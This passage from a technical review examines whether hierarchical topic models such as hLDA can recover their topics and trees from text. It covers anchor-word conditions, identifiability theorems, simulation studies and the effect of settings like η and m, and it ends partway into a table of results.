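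Dasgupta and colleagues raise a different problem, which more text cannot solve. A reader may want one weather topic, but articles about hurricanes, blizzards and droughts use different words. If the text comes from such subtopics, the expected co-occurrence matrix equals the one for the reader's ideal topics plus a term that depends on how much the subtopics vary. Fitting the ideal number of topics to this matrix will not in general recover the ideal topics.

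Their solution is to find many candidate anchors and let a person group them. They tested it on 20 Newsgroups with 500 candidates, using the posts' labels in place of a person to pick ten anchors for each newsgroup. They then predicted the newsgroup of each post from the ten posts with the most similar topic weights. Accuracy was 14% with the 20 topics the algorithm chose by itself, 22% with all 500 candidates, and 34% with the best version of the 20 grouped topics. Some of this gain must come from the labels, but the algorithm's own 20 topics evidently did not match the 20 newsgroups.

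Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, impose anchor words as a constraint on the factorization, without claiming that such words exist or that a topic model produced the text. The first anchor is the word whose vector of counts across documents is farthest from the origin, and each later anchor is the word farthest from the space spanned by the earlier ones. They regard this as selecting informative variables, much as one might choose predictors for a regression.

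The constraint makes the method fast and repeatable, since the same word counts always give the same topics. It also means that a document containing none of the anchor words has no topics, which would be impossible in an ordinary topic model. Phelan and Campbell say such documents are rare in collections of reasonable size.

They used the method to study how reviewers describe Canadian beers. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the documents many times but kept the anchors fixed. Otherwise each sample could have produced different anchors, and a topic about coffee flavours in one sample might have had no counterpart in the next. Their error bars therefore show how much beers differ on a given set of topics, but don't include uncertainty about the topics themselves.

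## Whether anchor conditions can hold for nested topics

Anchor words make flat topics recoverable if documents also mix the topics in sufficiently varied ways. A topic tree restricts the mixtures, because a document that uses the football topic also uses its parent topic, sport. We can see the effect of this restriction by making the two topics in the earlier three-word example a parent and a child.

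### A parent and child on three words

The words are again "match", "goalkeeper" and "ball". The parent topic, sport, is P = (0.6, 0, 0.4), and the child topic, football, is C = (0, 0.6, 0.4). Suppose that no document gives football more weight than sport. Now replace C by

C′ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4),

which is the average of P and C. A document with weights of 0.7 on P and 0.3 on C becomes one with 0.4 on P and 0.6 on C′, and its expected word frequencies stay the same:

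0.7P + 0.3C = 0.4P + 0.6C′ = (0.42, 0.18, 0.4).

The weights change as they did for narrow and broad hockey, from p and c to p − c and 2c, so both versions fit every document exactly. More text won't help, and the answer depends on what we ask for. If the documents range from pure sport to an even split, the usual criteria disagree:

| Criterion | Version it selects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every topic has an anchor word | C | "Match" occurs only in P and "goalkeeper" only in C. With C′, "match" occurs in both topics, so P has no anchor. |
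| Fewest words per topic | C | C uses two words and C′ uses three. |
| Minimum volume | C′ | The segment from P to C′ is half as long as the one from P to C and still contains every document. |
| Fewest topics per document | C′ | A document split evenly between P and C needs only C′. |

So it isn't enough to ask for a sparse solution. Sparse topics favour C and sparse document weights favour C′. (If every football document had strictly more sport than football, both versions would use the same number of topics per document, and counting topics would decide nothing.)

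The same replacement works with any number of topics. If one topic's weight never exceeds another's, we can replace the first topic with the average of the two, which halves the volume of the shape enclosing the documents. Chen and colleagues call a model identifiable under minimum volume if no different model fits equally well with the same or a smaller volume, so a model with a nested pair of this kind is never identifiable in this sense. It also fails their sufficiently scattered condition, which requires any vector x with x·w ≥ 0 for every document's weights w to have length at most the sum of its entries. Let x have 1 for the parent, −1 for the child and 0 elsewhere. Then x·w is the parent's weight minus the child's, which is never negative, but x has length √2 and its entries sum to zero.

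A child topic can have anchor words, but nesting rules out pure documents for it. Football can be the only topic that generates the word "goalkeeper", however the documents mix their topics. A pure football document would contain football without its parent topic, sport, which nesting doesn't allow.

How much this matters depends on how large a share of a document the child topic can take. If football's share can reach t, the shortest segment ends at (1 − t)P + tC. With t at 0.9, minimum volume returns a football topic that is only 10% sport. But in the three-level trees of Blei and colleagues, the prior gives the root 40% to 60% of nearly every document. On such documents, a minimum-volume method could return lower topics that are about 40% root vocabulary. LDA implicitly minimizes volume when its document-level Dirichlet parameters equal one, which may partly explain why "the" and "of"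 ranked high in almost every flat topic that Blei and colleagues sampled.

Whether anchor words can exist also depends on the kind of tree. In a shared-vocabulary tree, a child topic contains only the words it adds to its parent, so both can have anchor words. In a summary tree, the parent is an average of its children, so every word in a child also occurs in the parent, and every word in the parent occurs in at least one child. None of these topics therefore has an anchor word.

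### A fixed split between levels

Anchor words are not enough if the root takes the same share of every document. Suppose a root topic has two children, tennis and football, and every document draws exactly half its words from the root. Here are two versions of the topics:

| | the | ball | racket | goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, version 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis, version 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
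| Football, version 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Root, version 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis, version 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Football, version 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected frequencies, tennis document | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected frequencies, football document | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both versions give the same frequencies and have an anchor word for every topic. The root's anchor is "the" in version 1 and "ball" in version 2. Each word is equally common in all documents, so the text doesn't show which one belongs to the root alone.

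In general, suppose a root topic has K children and takes a fixed share r of every document. The children's weights then sum to 1 − r, so the root's weight is always r/(1 − r) times their total. The document weights therefore span only K dimensions, although there are K + 1 topics, and the second-moment matrix R cannot have full rank. Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues impose a similar full-rank condition in *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2018) and see no hope of telling topics apart without it.

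The topic weights lose more dimensions in deeper trees. If each level has a fixed share of every document, all documents on the same path have the same weights. A three-level tree in which each upper topic has two children has seven topics but only four paths, so its weights span four dimensions.

Letting the split vary restores the rank. For example, in a tennis document that takes 60% of its words from the root, "racket" makes up 32% in both versions, but "the" makes up 48% in version 1 and 44% in version 2. However, if the split varies only slightly, the margin γ in the anchor-word theorem is small. With the settings of Blei and colleagues, the root's share has a standard deviation of 0.05. If each document uses one of two equally common children, γ is at most four times the variance, or 0.01, compared with 1/3 when tennis and football were unrelated topics. The required number of documents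 grows like 1/γ², so this factor alone increases it more than a thousandfold.

### Paths as shapes that share corners

Recovering the topics still leaves the tree. Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, asked whether text determines the tree as well, a question that they found unexplored. Their tree-directed topic model is a simplified relative of hLDA with a finite tree. It produces a document as follows:

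1. Choose one path from the root to a leaf. Each path has its own probability.
2. Draw the document's weights over the topics on that path from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which treats all levels alike.
3. Draw the words as in LDA, using only those topics.

Each path is a small LDA model, and paths share topics wherever they overlap. A tree with only one path is ordinary LDA.

The expected word frequencies of documents on a three-topic path fill a triangle with the path's topics at its corners. All the triangles meet at the root topic. The hockey and baseball triangles also share the edge from root to sport.

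If we know which topics are the corners of each triangle, we can work out the tree by counting. Suppose there are four paths, with hockey and baseball under sport, and elections and courts under politics. The root belongs to all four paths, sport and politics belong to two each, and the other topics belong to one each. Topics that belong to more paths go higher in the tree. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the sets of topics on the paths determine the tree uniquely if every topic above the leaves has at least two children.

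Without that condition, a parent and its only child can trade places, as sport and hockey did earlier. Chakraborty and colleagues found this problem in the four-level tree they selected for 641 *New York Times* articles, where each topic on the third level had a single child. They point out that the last two levels are interchangeable in the model, so a reader should not assume the lower one is more specialized.

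### The conditions for identifying the tree

The identifiability theorems concern very long documents, whose observed word frequencies approach their expected frequencies. In that limit, a large corpus shows exactly which mixtures of words occur and how often. The theory uses four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | No topic is a mixture of the other topics on its path | Every topic is a corner, so the shapes reveal the topics |
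| A2 | No two paths have the same shape | Models with nearly the same shapes have nearly the same tree |
| B1 | Two shapes with the same number of dimensions never lie in the same flat space (two triangles never share a plane, for example) | We can tell overlapping paths apart |
| B2 | Every path has positive probability | Every path produces some documents |

Suppose two models satisfy B1 and B2 and produce the same distribution of documents at every length. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the models must have the same number of paths, with the same shapes and probabilities, and the same Dirichlet parameters. If A1 also holds, the models have the same topics in the same tree, apart from the order of topics within unbranched chains.

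The proof removes one path at a time, starting with the shape that has the fewest dimensions. Suppose it is a line segment. Other segments can meet its line only at single points, and triangles spread their documents over an area, so the probability that another path's document lands on this line is zero. The documents on the line therefore determine the segment and its probability. We then subtract that path and repeat.

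An analyst can't make sure that every tree the software evaluates satisfies B1 and B2. A second theorem therefore requires only the true model to satisfy them, but the competing models must then have the correct number of paths.

No anchor words are necessary, but B1 matters a great deal. Suppose every combination of weights is equally likely, so documents fill each triangle evenly. If we cut a triangle in two with a line from one corner, we get two paths that together produce the same documents as the original triangle. For example, if sport in a summary tree is the average of hockey and baseball, it lies halfway between them, so the two paths through sport are the two halves of a triangle with corners at the root, hockey and baseball. If the two paths are equally common, the tree produces the same text as a flat LDA model with three topics.

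In another counterexample from Chakraborty and colleagues, four topics are the corners of a rectangle. Cutting the rectangle along one diagonal gives two triangles that share the topics at the ends of the diagonal, so those two topics go at the top of the tree and the other two become leaves. Cutting along the other diagonal swaps the general and specialized topics, even though the documents, the topics and the branching pattern stay the same.

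The theorem also requires every combination of positive weights on each path to be possible, though the weights need not follow a Dirichlet distribution. This assumption excludes the nested example with P and C, because its documents occupy only the half of the segment between them that runs from P to C′. If the child's weight is spread evenly, a tree-directed model with uniform weights fits P and C′ perfectly and will recover C′ rather than C.

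### Finding the tree with anchor words

Long documents are unnecessary if every topic has an anchor word. In the tree-directed model, the weights on each path vary freely, so R always has full rank and the theorem for flat topic models applies. The anchor-word algorithm can then recover both the topics and R from enough documents, even if each has only two words.

R's entry for two topics is zero unless some path includes both, which is enough to recover the tree. In the sport and politics example, with equally likely paths and a Dirichlet parameter of one, the entry is 1/24 for the root and sport, 1/48 for sport and hockey, and zero for hockey and baseball. A group of topics forms a complete path if all the entries between them are nonzero and no other topic can be added without introducing a zero. By the counting argument, these paths determine the tree.

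Chakraborty and colleagues describe this pattern of zeros and leave its use for estimating trees to future work. Estimates from a real corpus would rarely be exactly zero, so an analyst would have to choose a threshold. The method also relies on each document following a single path. In the nHDP, documents mix branches, so the zeros disappear.

### How much text the theory requires

For estimation from finite data, Chakraborty and colleagues study posterior contraction, the rate at which a Bayesian posterior concentrates around the truth. They assume that the analyst already knows the tree's branching pattern and the Dirichlet parameter α, and that every path has J topics. With n documents of N words each, the error in the estimated distribution of documents shrinks at least as fast as

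√(log max(n, N) / n).

This error vanishes as the corpus grows even if the documents stay short. The bound for the topics is much weaker:

[(1/n + 1/N) log max(n, N)]^q, where q = 1 / (2(max(1, α)J − 1)).

For three levels and α no greater than one, q is 1/4. With 10,000 documents of 300 words each, the bound is about 0.42, ignoring constants, while the greatest possible distance between two topics is about 1.41. Adding documents does not lower the bound, because the 1/N term dominates and the logarithm grows. Halving the bound with the same 10,000 documents would require about 8,700 words per document, 29 times as many. In a five-level tree, where q is 1/8, longer documents alone could never halve the corresponding bound.

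The proof must ensure that noise from short documents does not hide the difference between two models. For a vocabulary of 500 words and two models 0.1 apart, its sufficient condition is met only when documents have more than three million words each. The *New York Times* articles that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed average about 200 words.

Even a small error under this bound would not guarantee a correct tree. The distance compares the total region covered by the estimated paths with the total region covered by the true ones, and the two ways of cutting the rectangle cover the same region. Separating the paths requires further conditions. The theorem also assumes that every word has at least a fixed positive probability in every topic, which excludes anchor words. Chakraborty and colleagues make this assumption for technical reasons, but as a result their rate and the anchor-word theorem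 apply to different models.

The bound is probably loose, since errors fell faster in their simulations than it implies. They conjecture that the topic error shrinks like 1/√n once documents exceed some minimum length, which nobody has determined. They have not proved that any procedure finds an unknown branching pattern as the corpus grows.

### Layers of topics that are on or off

Another line of work replaces document weights with switches. In the deep discrete encoder that Lee and Gu (2025) introduce in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, each topic in a document is either on or off, and the topics form layers that get smaller toward the top. The model first switches each top topic on or off independently. A topic in a lower layer is then on with probability

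1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + ...

Each A is 1 if its topic in the layer above is on and 0 otherwise. A coefficient b of zero means there is no link. For text, each word's count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the exponential of a similar sum. A topic can have several parents, so the diagram need not be a tree.

Lee and Gu call a variable a pure child if it has only one parent. Their first theorem requires at least two pure children for every topic. It also requires the remaining variables in the layer below to respond differently to any two patterns of switches, which a third pure child for every topic would ensure. If the number of topics in each layer is known, the data then determine all the links and coefficients, apart from the order in which topics are numbered within each layer.

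A pure child in the bottom layer is much like an anchor word, so requiring three pure children per topic there amounts to requiring about three anchor words per topic instead of one. Higher up in a tree, every child is pure because it has only one parent, so three children per topic are enough.

Two children would not be enough, because the model would have more unknowns than independent frequencies to determine them. Suppose hockey and baseball are the only children of sport, a top topic. The model has five unknowns: how often sport is on, and how often each child is on with sport and without it. Hockey and baseball can be on or off in four combinations, whose frequencies sum to one, so only three are independent. With a third child, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. A tree that always divides topics in two, which Chakraborty and colleagues can allow, therefore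 has too few children per topic for this kind of model.

The proof works upward from the words. It first recovers the distribution of the lowest layer of topics, using the fact that certain tensor decompositions are unique (a tensor is a table with more than two dimensions). It then treats that layer as observed data for the next one.

A weaker result does not require pure children. Suppose the variables below each layer can be divided into three groups, so that every topic can be paired with a different child in each of two groups and has at least one child in the third. The model is then generically identifiable, which means that identifiability can fail only on a set of parameter values with zero volume, such as those where two coefficients cancel exactly.

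Lee and Gu also prove that, for an identifiable model with bounded coefficients and known layer sizes, the best fit under a suitable sparsity penalty has an error that shrinks like 1/√n, and the probability of getting any link wrong goes to zero. They warn that finding this fit is a separate problem, since there may be exponentially many local optima.

This model can only approximate strict nesting, because its formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. Hockey always has some chance of being on without sport (about 0.7% if s = −5). If that chance were zero, the old ambiguity would return, because we could describe a document with sport and hockey both on as one with sport off and a broader hockey topic on, whose coefficients are the sums of the original two. Under that description, sport's pure children would depend on both topics, so requiring pure children favours the narrower hockey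 topic, as anchor words do.

### Sparse topics and persistent topics

Anandkumar and colleagues study which words each topic uses. For ordinary bags of words, they restate an earlier result that topics are generically identifiable without anchor words if three conditions hold. The topics must be linearly independent, R must have full rank, and any group of two or more topics must use at least as many different words as the number of topics in the group plus d, where d is the number of words in the largest topic.

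This condition also excludes broad children. If a child uses all of its parent's words, the two together use at most d words, but the condition requires d + 2. Anandkumar and colleagues add that the smallest topic must have more than half as many words as the largest, which would be hard to satisfy in a tree with a broad root and specialized leaves.

If topics outnumber words, they cannot all have anchor words, and bags of words generally do not identify them. For example, a vocabulary of four words allows six topics that each use a different pair of words, with both words equally likely. A document divided evenly between the topics {game, team} and {puck, ice} then has the same expected word frequencies as one divided evenly between {game, puck} and {team, ice}.

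Anandkumar and colleagues solve this by assuming that topics are persistent, so that each run of s successive words comes from the same topic. With s = 2, a document about {game, team} and {puck, ice} never has "game" and "puck" in the same run, but a document about the other two topics often does. Short phrases in effect provide a much larger vocabulary. The theorem has three requirements:

- The appropriate higher-order version of R has full rank.
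- We can assign each topic a different set of s words from its own vocabulary.
- Any dˢ topics are linearly independent, where d is again the number of words in the largest topic.

The topics are then generically identifiable from documents of at least 2s words. In the six-topic example, the probabilities within each pair must be slightly unequal to meet the last requirement. The number of linearly independent topics can't exceed the vocabulary size, so with s = 2 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, no topic can use more than 100 of them. A root topic full of function words could easily exceed that limit.

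Topic trees seldom have more topics than words, but persistence is still useful for nested topics because it can distinguish C from C′. Suppose the earlier document, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, now consists of runs of two words. If the topics are P and C, "match" never comes before "goalkeeper" within a run, because no topic contains both words. If they are P and C′, this happens in 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.4%, of runs. The text then determines which version is right, without a preference for anchor words or small volumes. However, real topics don't change at fixed intervals, and neighbouring words also depend on grammar.

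### How close the theorems come to hLDA

None of these results covers hLDA as Blei and colleagues define it. Its topics come from a Dirichlet distribution over the whole vocabulary, so every word has positive probability in every topic. This rules out exact anchor words, and it also means that no word can be absent from a topic, as Anandkumar and colleagues require. The deep discrete encoder is a different model that uses binary variables instead of level weights and does not restrict each document to one path.

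The tree-directed theorem comes closest. On a finite tree with a fixed number of levels, hLDA's stick-breaking step gives positive density to every combination of level weights. Chakraborty and colleagues allow any such distribution, so their identifiability argument should apply to this restricted version, given very long documents and topics that satisfy their conditions. The argument does not extend to the nested Chinese restaurant process, which has infinitely many possible paths and is expected to keep adding branches as the corpus grows.

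Even for the restricted version, the guarantee depends on documents that no real corpus would contain. With Blei and colleagues' settings, the probability that a document draws less than 10% of its words from the root is below 10⁻²⁰. Almost all documents lie in the middle of their path's shape, far from the corners that the theorem uses to identify the topics. To locate those corners, hLDA has to extrapolate using the assumed distribution of level weights, so the analyst's choice of m and π affects how it divides words between parent and child.

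## Recovering a tree planted in simulated text

No theorem covers hLDA as its users run it, but researchers can test it on simulated text. They invent a tree and its topics, generate documents from them, and give only the documents to the fitting program. Then they compare the tree the program returns with the planted one.

When the recovered tree is wrong, researchers can also diagnose the error by comparing its posterior probability with that of the planted tree. If the planted tree scores higher, the search failed to find it. If the planted tree scores lower, the search worked, but there was too little text to outweigh the prior, or the prior was wrong for these documents. If two trees produce exactly the same distribution of documents, no amount of text will distinguish them, which is a failure of identifiability.

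### Eight trees out of ten

Blei and colleagues generated ten collections from hLDA, each with 100 documents of 250 words and a vocabulary of 100. The trees had three levels, γ was 1, and the topics' Dirichlet parameter η was 0.005. The Gibbs sampler recovered the planted tree exactly for eight of the ten collections.

In one of the other two, it wrongly allocated a single path. Blei and colleagues don't say whether the correct version would have scored higher, so either the search or the amount of text could have caused the error. In the other, the returned tree had a higher posterior probability than the planted one, and they attribute this to finite data. Suppose a document has a leaf to itself, next to a leaf shared by nine others. With γ = 1, the prior makes the document nine times as likely to join the nine as to sit alone. If it contains almost no words from the bottom level, its text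 can't outweigh the prior, and a tree without the document's separate leaf has a higher posterior probability.

Blei and colleagues warn that we can't expect to find the exact tree in general. Their small η gives topics with few words and little overlap, and they expect trees to be harder to identify when topics are similar or words have several senses. ("Pitch" belongs to both baseball and music, for example.) We can work out how much the small η helped. If we draw a topic from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution over V words, then draw two words from that topic, they are the same word with average probability

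(η + 1) / (Vη + 1).

In the simulation, two words drawn at random from the same topic have an average 67% chance of being the same word, so a typical topic puts most of its probability on one or two words. For the computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,539 words and η between 0.5 and 2.0, the prior gives a chance of only 0.1% to 0.2%. Fitted topics can be more concentrated than the prior implies, but the planted topics were probably far easier to tell apart than the topics in a real journal.

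### Larger trees

In their first paper on hLDA, Blei and colleagues had tried harder problems, with 1,000 words in each document. In the first demonstration, 25 words formed a 5 × 5 grid and each topic was a bar across it. The root was the bottom row. Its children were the leftmost column, which had two children of its own, and the rightmost column, which had one. The sampler found the correct tree from 100 documents. The documents drew more of their words from the higher levels, which helped keep the rightmost column's only child below it in the tree.

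They then planted five larger trees and generated 50 collections of 100 documents from each. Because the sampler can get stuck in local optima, they restarted it 25 times and kept the run with the highest average posterior score. The last four columns of the table show how many of the 50 collections gave each result.

| Second-level topics | Leaves under each | Exact tree | One leaf wrong | Two leaves wrong | Other errors |
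|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7, 6, 5 | 35 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 24 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6, 4 | 26 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 15 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 25 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

Overall, half the recovered trees matched the planted tree exactly, and the rest differed by at most three nodes. The topics were less distinctive than those in the later simulation. With η at 0.1, two words drawn from the same topic were the same only 10% of the time. Each leaf also had only about four to six documents. The paper doesn't compare the scores of the wrong trees with those of the planted ones, so we can't tell how many errors came from the search and how many from the sample size.

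In a related test on 210 collections generated from flat topics, the Chinese restaurant process inferred the number of topics better than Bayes factors, a standard way of comparing models. Both methods were somewhat sensitive to η. An analyst with real text doesn't know the true value of η, which Blei and colleagues knew because they had chosen it.

### Knowing the shape of the tree

Chakraborty and colleagues made the problem easier by giving their sampler the planted branching pattern, so it only had to find the topics and place them correctly. To measure the error, they matched each planted path with an estimated one and added up the distances between their topics, ignoring the order of topics within a path.

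Their smaller tree had five topics on two paths that shared only the root, with a vocabulary of ten words. They varied the corpus from 200 to 5,000 documents of 50 or 100 words. The larger tree had seven topics on four paths and a vocabulary of 30 words, with 400 to 4,000 documents of 150 or 300 words. In both tests, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents, so quadrupling the documents roughly halved it. Longer documents reduced the error for the larger tree but made no clear difference for the smaller one. These results suggest that their theoretical bound is loose.

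The sampler could still put the right topics in the wrong places. In one run on the seven-topic tree, it found a close match for every planted topic but put the match for the root at a leaf. The arrangement had not improved after 10,000 iterations. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a local optimum, and restarting the sampler solved it. For the main results, they ran eight chains each time and kept the one with the highest likelihood. Every topic was then in its correct place in the tree.

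Next, they tested what happens when the assumed tree is wrong. They generated 400 documents of 60 words from the five-topic tree, fitted eight trees to 70% of them, and measured the likelihood of the rest. They did this ten times. Among the five candidates with five topics, including a single path equivalent to flat LDA, the planted tree predicted best. But three larger trees, all containing the planted one, did almost as well. A larger tree can give its extra paths very little probability and produce nearly the same documents.

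Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also looked at the probability of each tree's rarest path, which was noticeably lower in the trees with too many paths. A low probability is a useful warning sign, but in real text a rare path might also represent a genuine small subject.

### Links between layers

The deep discrete encoder has layers of topics that are either on or off, and the goal is to recover the links between layers. Lee and Gu measured the share of possible links that their program correctly marked as present or absent. They tested binary, count and continuous data, with 500 to 8,000 samples and 100 simulations for each setting.

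In their results, accuracy was higher under a stronger identifiability condition. The data were binary, with layers of 54 observed variables, 18 topics and 6 higher topics. When every topic had two pure children (children with no other parent), accuracy rose from 91.0% at 500 samples to 99.8% at 8,000. When no topic had any pure children, the model was still generically identifiable, but accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 96.8%.

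These results depended on a good starting point, which Lee and Gu obtained by decomposing the data matrix one layer at a time (a spectral start). They compared it with random starts on a small model with 18 observed variables, 6 topics and 2 higher topics:

| Data | Start | Accuracy, 1,000 samples | Accuracy, 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Random | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Binary | Spectral | 96.6% | 99.2% |
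| Counts | Random | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| Counts | Spectral | 99.9% | 100% |

The random starts failed because of the search, since the model is identifiable and the results from the spectral start show that 1,000 samples are nearly enough. More data didn't help the random starts. Even 74% is a poor score, because 88 of the 120 possible links are absent and a program that reported no links would score 73%.

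Deeper models were harder. Lee and Gu used continuous data, the easiest kind, and always put two variables in the top layer and six in the layer below it. They recovered the links to the observed data almost perfectly at every depth, but not the links at the top:

| Hidden layers | Top-link accuracy, 500 samples | Top-link accuracy, 16,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 91% |
| 4 | 64% | 73% |
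| 5 | 60% | 64% |

Lee and Gu explain that uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer. The figures for four and five layers are even weaker than they look. In both patterns of links that the paper defines for its simulations, at least 8 of the 12 possible top links exist. If the deep models follow either pattern, one could score at least 67% by reporting that all 12 links exist. In that case, the program hardly recovers the most general part of the hierarchy, which a reader would probably look at first.

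In all these tests, the program was given the correct layer sizes. When it had to choose the sizes itself in a three-layer model, it always got the bottom layer right. It chose correctly for the middle layer in 28% of cases with 500 samples and 92% with 16,000. For the top layer the figures were 65% and 95%, but there were usually only two sizes to choose from. These percentages don't measure how a wrong size distorts the links.

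### Ten languages that LDA confused

Search can fail even without a hierarchy. Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues (2014), in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification*, planted very simple flat topics. Each topic was a language, no two languages shared a word, and each document was in one language, so every word was an anchor word and every document was pure.

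Even with the correct number of topics, LDA fitted by variational inference found the right model only about 20% of the time when the languages were equally common, and about 2% of the time when they were not. When it failed, it typically split one language, such as English, into two "dialects" and merged two others, such as French and Spanish.

Lancichinetti and colleagues point out that these alternatives are vast in number and can have log-likelihoods within about 2% of the correct model's. But the evidence for one model over another depends on the difference between their log-likelihoods, not the ratio. Take 1,000 documents of 100 words in ten equally common languages. Merging French and Spanish halves the probability of every word in 200 documents, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 13,900. Splitting English lets the model fit chance variation in its 100 documents, but that raises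 the log-likelihood by at most about 50. The text therefore overwhelmingly favours the correct model, and LDA fails because its search doesn't find it. Once LDA has merged French and Spanish, no other topic fits a French document better, because no other topic contains its words. To reach the correct model, the program has to merge the two English topics and separate French from Spanish, and small adjustments rarely do both.

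Under some conditions the wrong model scores higher. In an example with three languages of 20 words each and documents of 10 words, this happens when English makes up more than about 94% of the corpus. The usual symmetric LDA assumes that all topics are equally common, so it does not penalize splitting English. Longer documents or an asymmetric prior would help, but more documents of the same length would not, because the gains and losses grow together.

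A similar calculation shows how using too few topics can affect nested subjects. Suppose half the documents are in English and divide equally between music and science. Each of these subtopics has 950 equally likely words, 900 of them shared with the other. If the model is one topic short, it must either treat English as a single topic or merge two other languages. Combining music and science halves the probability of the words that appear in only one of them, which make up about 5% of the words in English documents and 2.6% of the whole corpus. Merging two other languages halves the probability of all their words. LDA therefore fits the corpus better by splitting English whenever two other languages together make up less than 2.6% of the documents. The resulting topics include two subtopics of a large subject and a mixture of two small, unrelated subjects, so an analyst who built a tree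 from them would start with topics from different levels.

Lancichinetti and colleagues propose a remedy, TopicMapping, that mainly changes the starting point. It links words that appear in the same documents more often than chance would predict, groups the linked words into clusters, and uses the clusters as initial topics. This solves the language problem almost immediately, because no link joins two languages. They also tried a less convenient test, in which documents could mix 20 topics and some generic words carried no information about topics. The planted model again had the highest likelihood, and standard LDA again had trouble finding it without a good starting point.

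Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann (2017), in *A network approach to topic models*, replaced LDA with a stochastic block model, a method for finding groups in networks. The model infers the number of topics and arranges both words and documents in hierarchical clusters. They found by statistical model selection that it described artificial and real corpora better than LDA, though this doesn't establish that the hierarchy is correct. *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora* (2019) tested LDA on benchmark collections with ten planted topics and found that it performed worse with too many topics as well as too few.

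### Documents that fit the model

In the hLDA and tree-directed experiments, the researchers generated documents from the same kind of model that they then fitted. Each document followed one path, and its words were independent draws from the topics on that path. The researchers also gave the program the correct number of levels, except where Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately fitted the wrong tree. Good results therefore show that the program can recover the structure of text that fits its assumptions. They can't show that newspaper articles or scientific abstracts fit those assumptions, or what the program does with documents that don't.

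Lee and Gu departed somewhat from this by generating data from a deep belief network, an older model whose top two layers have undirected links. Their program recovered the links and coefficients better than an algorithm designed for that network did. But the two models are similar, with the same layers of switches and, in this test, the same coefficients.

The tree experiments also don't test what happens when a tree is fitted to text generated from flat topics. A program that recovers every planted tree might still find convincing branches in documents generated without one. To measure how often this happens, researchers could generate documents from flat LDA, fit hLDA to them, and check whether the same branches reappear in new collections generated from the same topics.

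## How settings and random starts shape the inferred tree

In the simulated tests, researchers could fit hLDA with the settings that had generated the documents, but an analyst with real text has to choose them. Blei and colleagues say that these choices affect the tree's size and shape. They expect the most important settings to be η, which controls how concentrated the topics are, and the pair m and π, which divide a document's words between levels.

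### What each setting does

The restaurant parameter γ controls how likely a document is to start a new branch. For the 536 documents in the computer science corpus, the expected number of branches below the root under the prior is about two when γ is 0.1, seven when it is 1 and 40 when it is 10. But raising γ tenfold makes a new branch only ten times as probable relative to any existing one, and the evidence from a document's words is often stronger than that.

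The Dirichlet parameter η has a stronger effect. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and a bottom-level topic contains ten words from one document. A second document has ten words at that level, none of them the same as the first document's. If it starts a new topic, the probability of its first word is 1/1,000. If it joins the existing topic, the probability is η/(1,000η + 10). Continuing through all ten words gives these odds in favour of a new topic:

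| η | First word, existing topic | First word, new topic | Odds for a new topic, all ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00099 | 0.001 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 217 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.001 | about 185,000 to 1 |

Unrelated documents can share a topic with almost no penalty when η is large. A small η favours topics that concentrate on a few words, so the model needs more topics to cover the same text.

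The other two settings determine the fraction V of the remaining words that each level keeps:

V ~ Beta(mπ, (1 − m)π).

The fraction V has mean m and variance m(1 − m)/(π + 1). In a tree of unlimited depth, lowering m moves words to deeper levels. If π is large, the expected depth of a 127-word abstract under the prior is about eight levels when m is 0.5 and about 19 when m is 0.25. In a three-level tree, the same change reduces the root's average share of words from 50% to 25% and raises the bottom level's from 25% to 56%. A large π keeps every document close to these averages, which Blei and colleagues say makes trees more interpretable. When m is 0.5 and π is 2, every value of V is equally likely.

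Some passages in the paper swap m and π, and the formula for redrawing a word's level swaps m and 1 − m. The second swap makes no difference at m = 0.5, the value chosen in the paper. At m = 0.25, a program that followed the formula would keep three quarters of the remaining words at each level instead of one quarter.

Blei and colleagues fixed the settings in advance for the trees they displayed. For exploring a collection, they advise analysts to try various settings and look for a tree that suits their purpose. For prediction, they recommend putting priors on the settings and inferring them from the text. They used these two approaches on the same abstracts and got trees of 25 and about 140 topics, though the trees also differed in depth. Trying several settings is reasonable for browsing, but the chosen tree then partly reflects what the analyst hoped to see.

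### Ten runs at each setting

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, tested hLDA on four collections that people had already sorted into categories. The Russian news articles from Lenta and the posts in 20 Newsgroups had one level of labels, while the research abstracts from the Web of Science index and the Amazon product reviews had two. The main comparisons used balanced versions of the two-level collections, without the small categories.

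They set the depth to three levels and ran hLDA ten times for each of seven values of η. The table gives the range of topic counts across the ten runs for four of those values.

| Collection and human labels | Tree level | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
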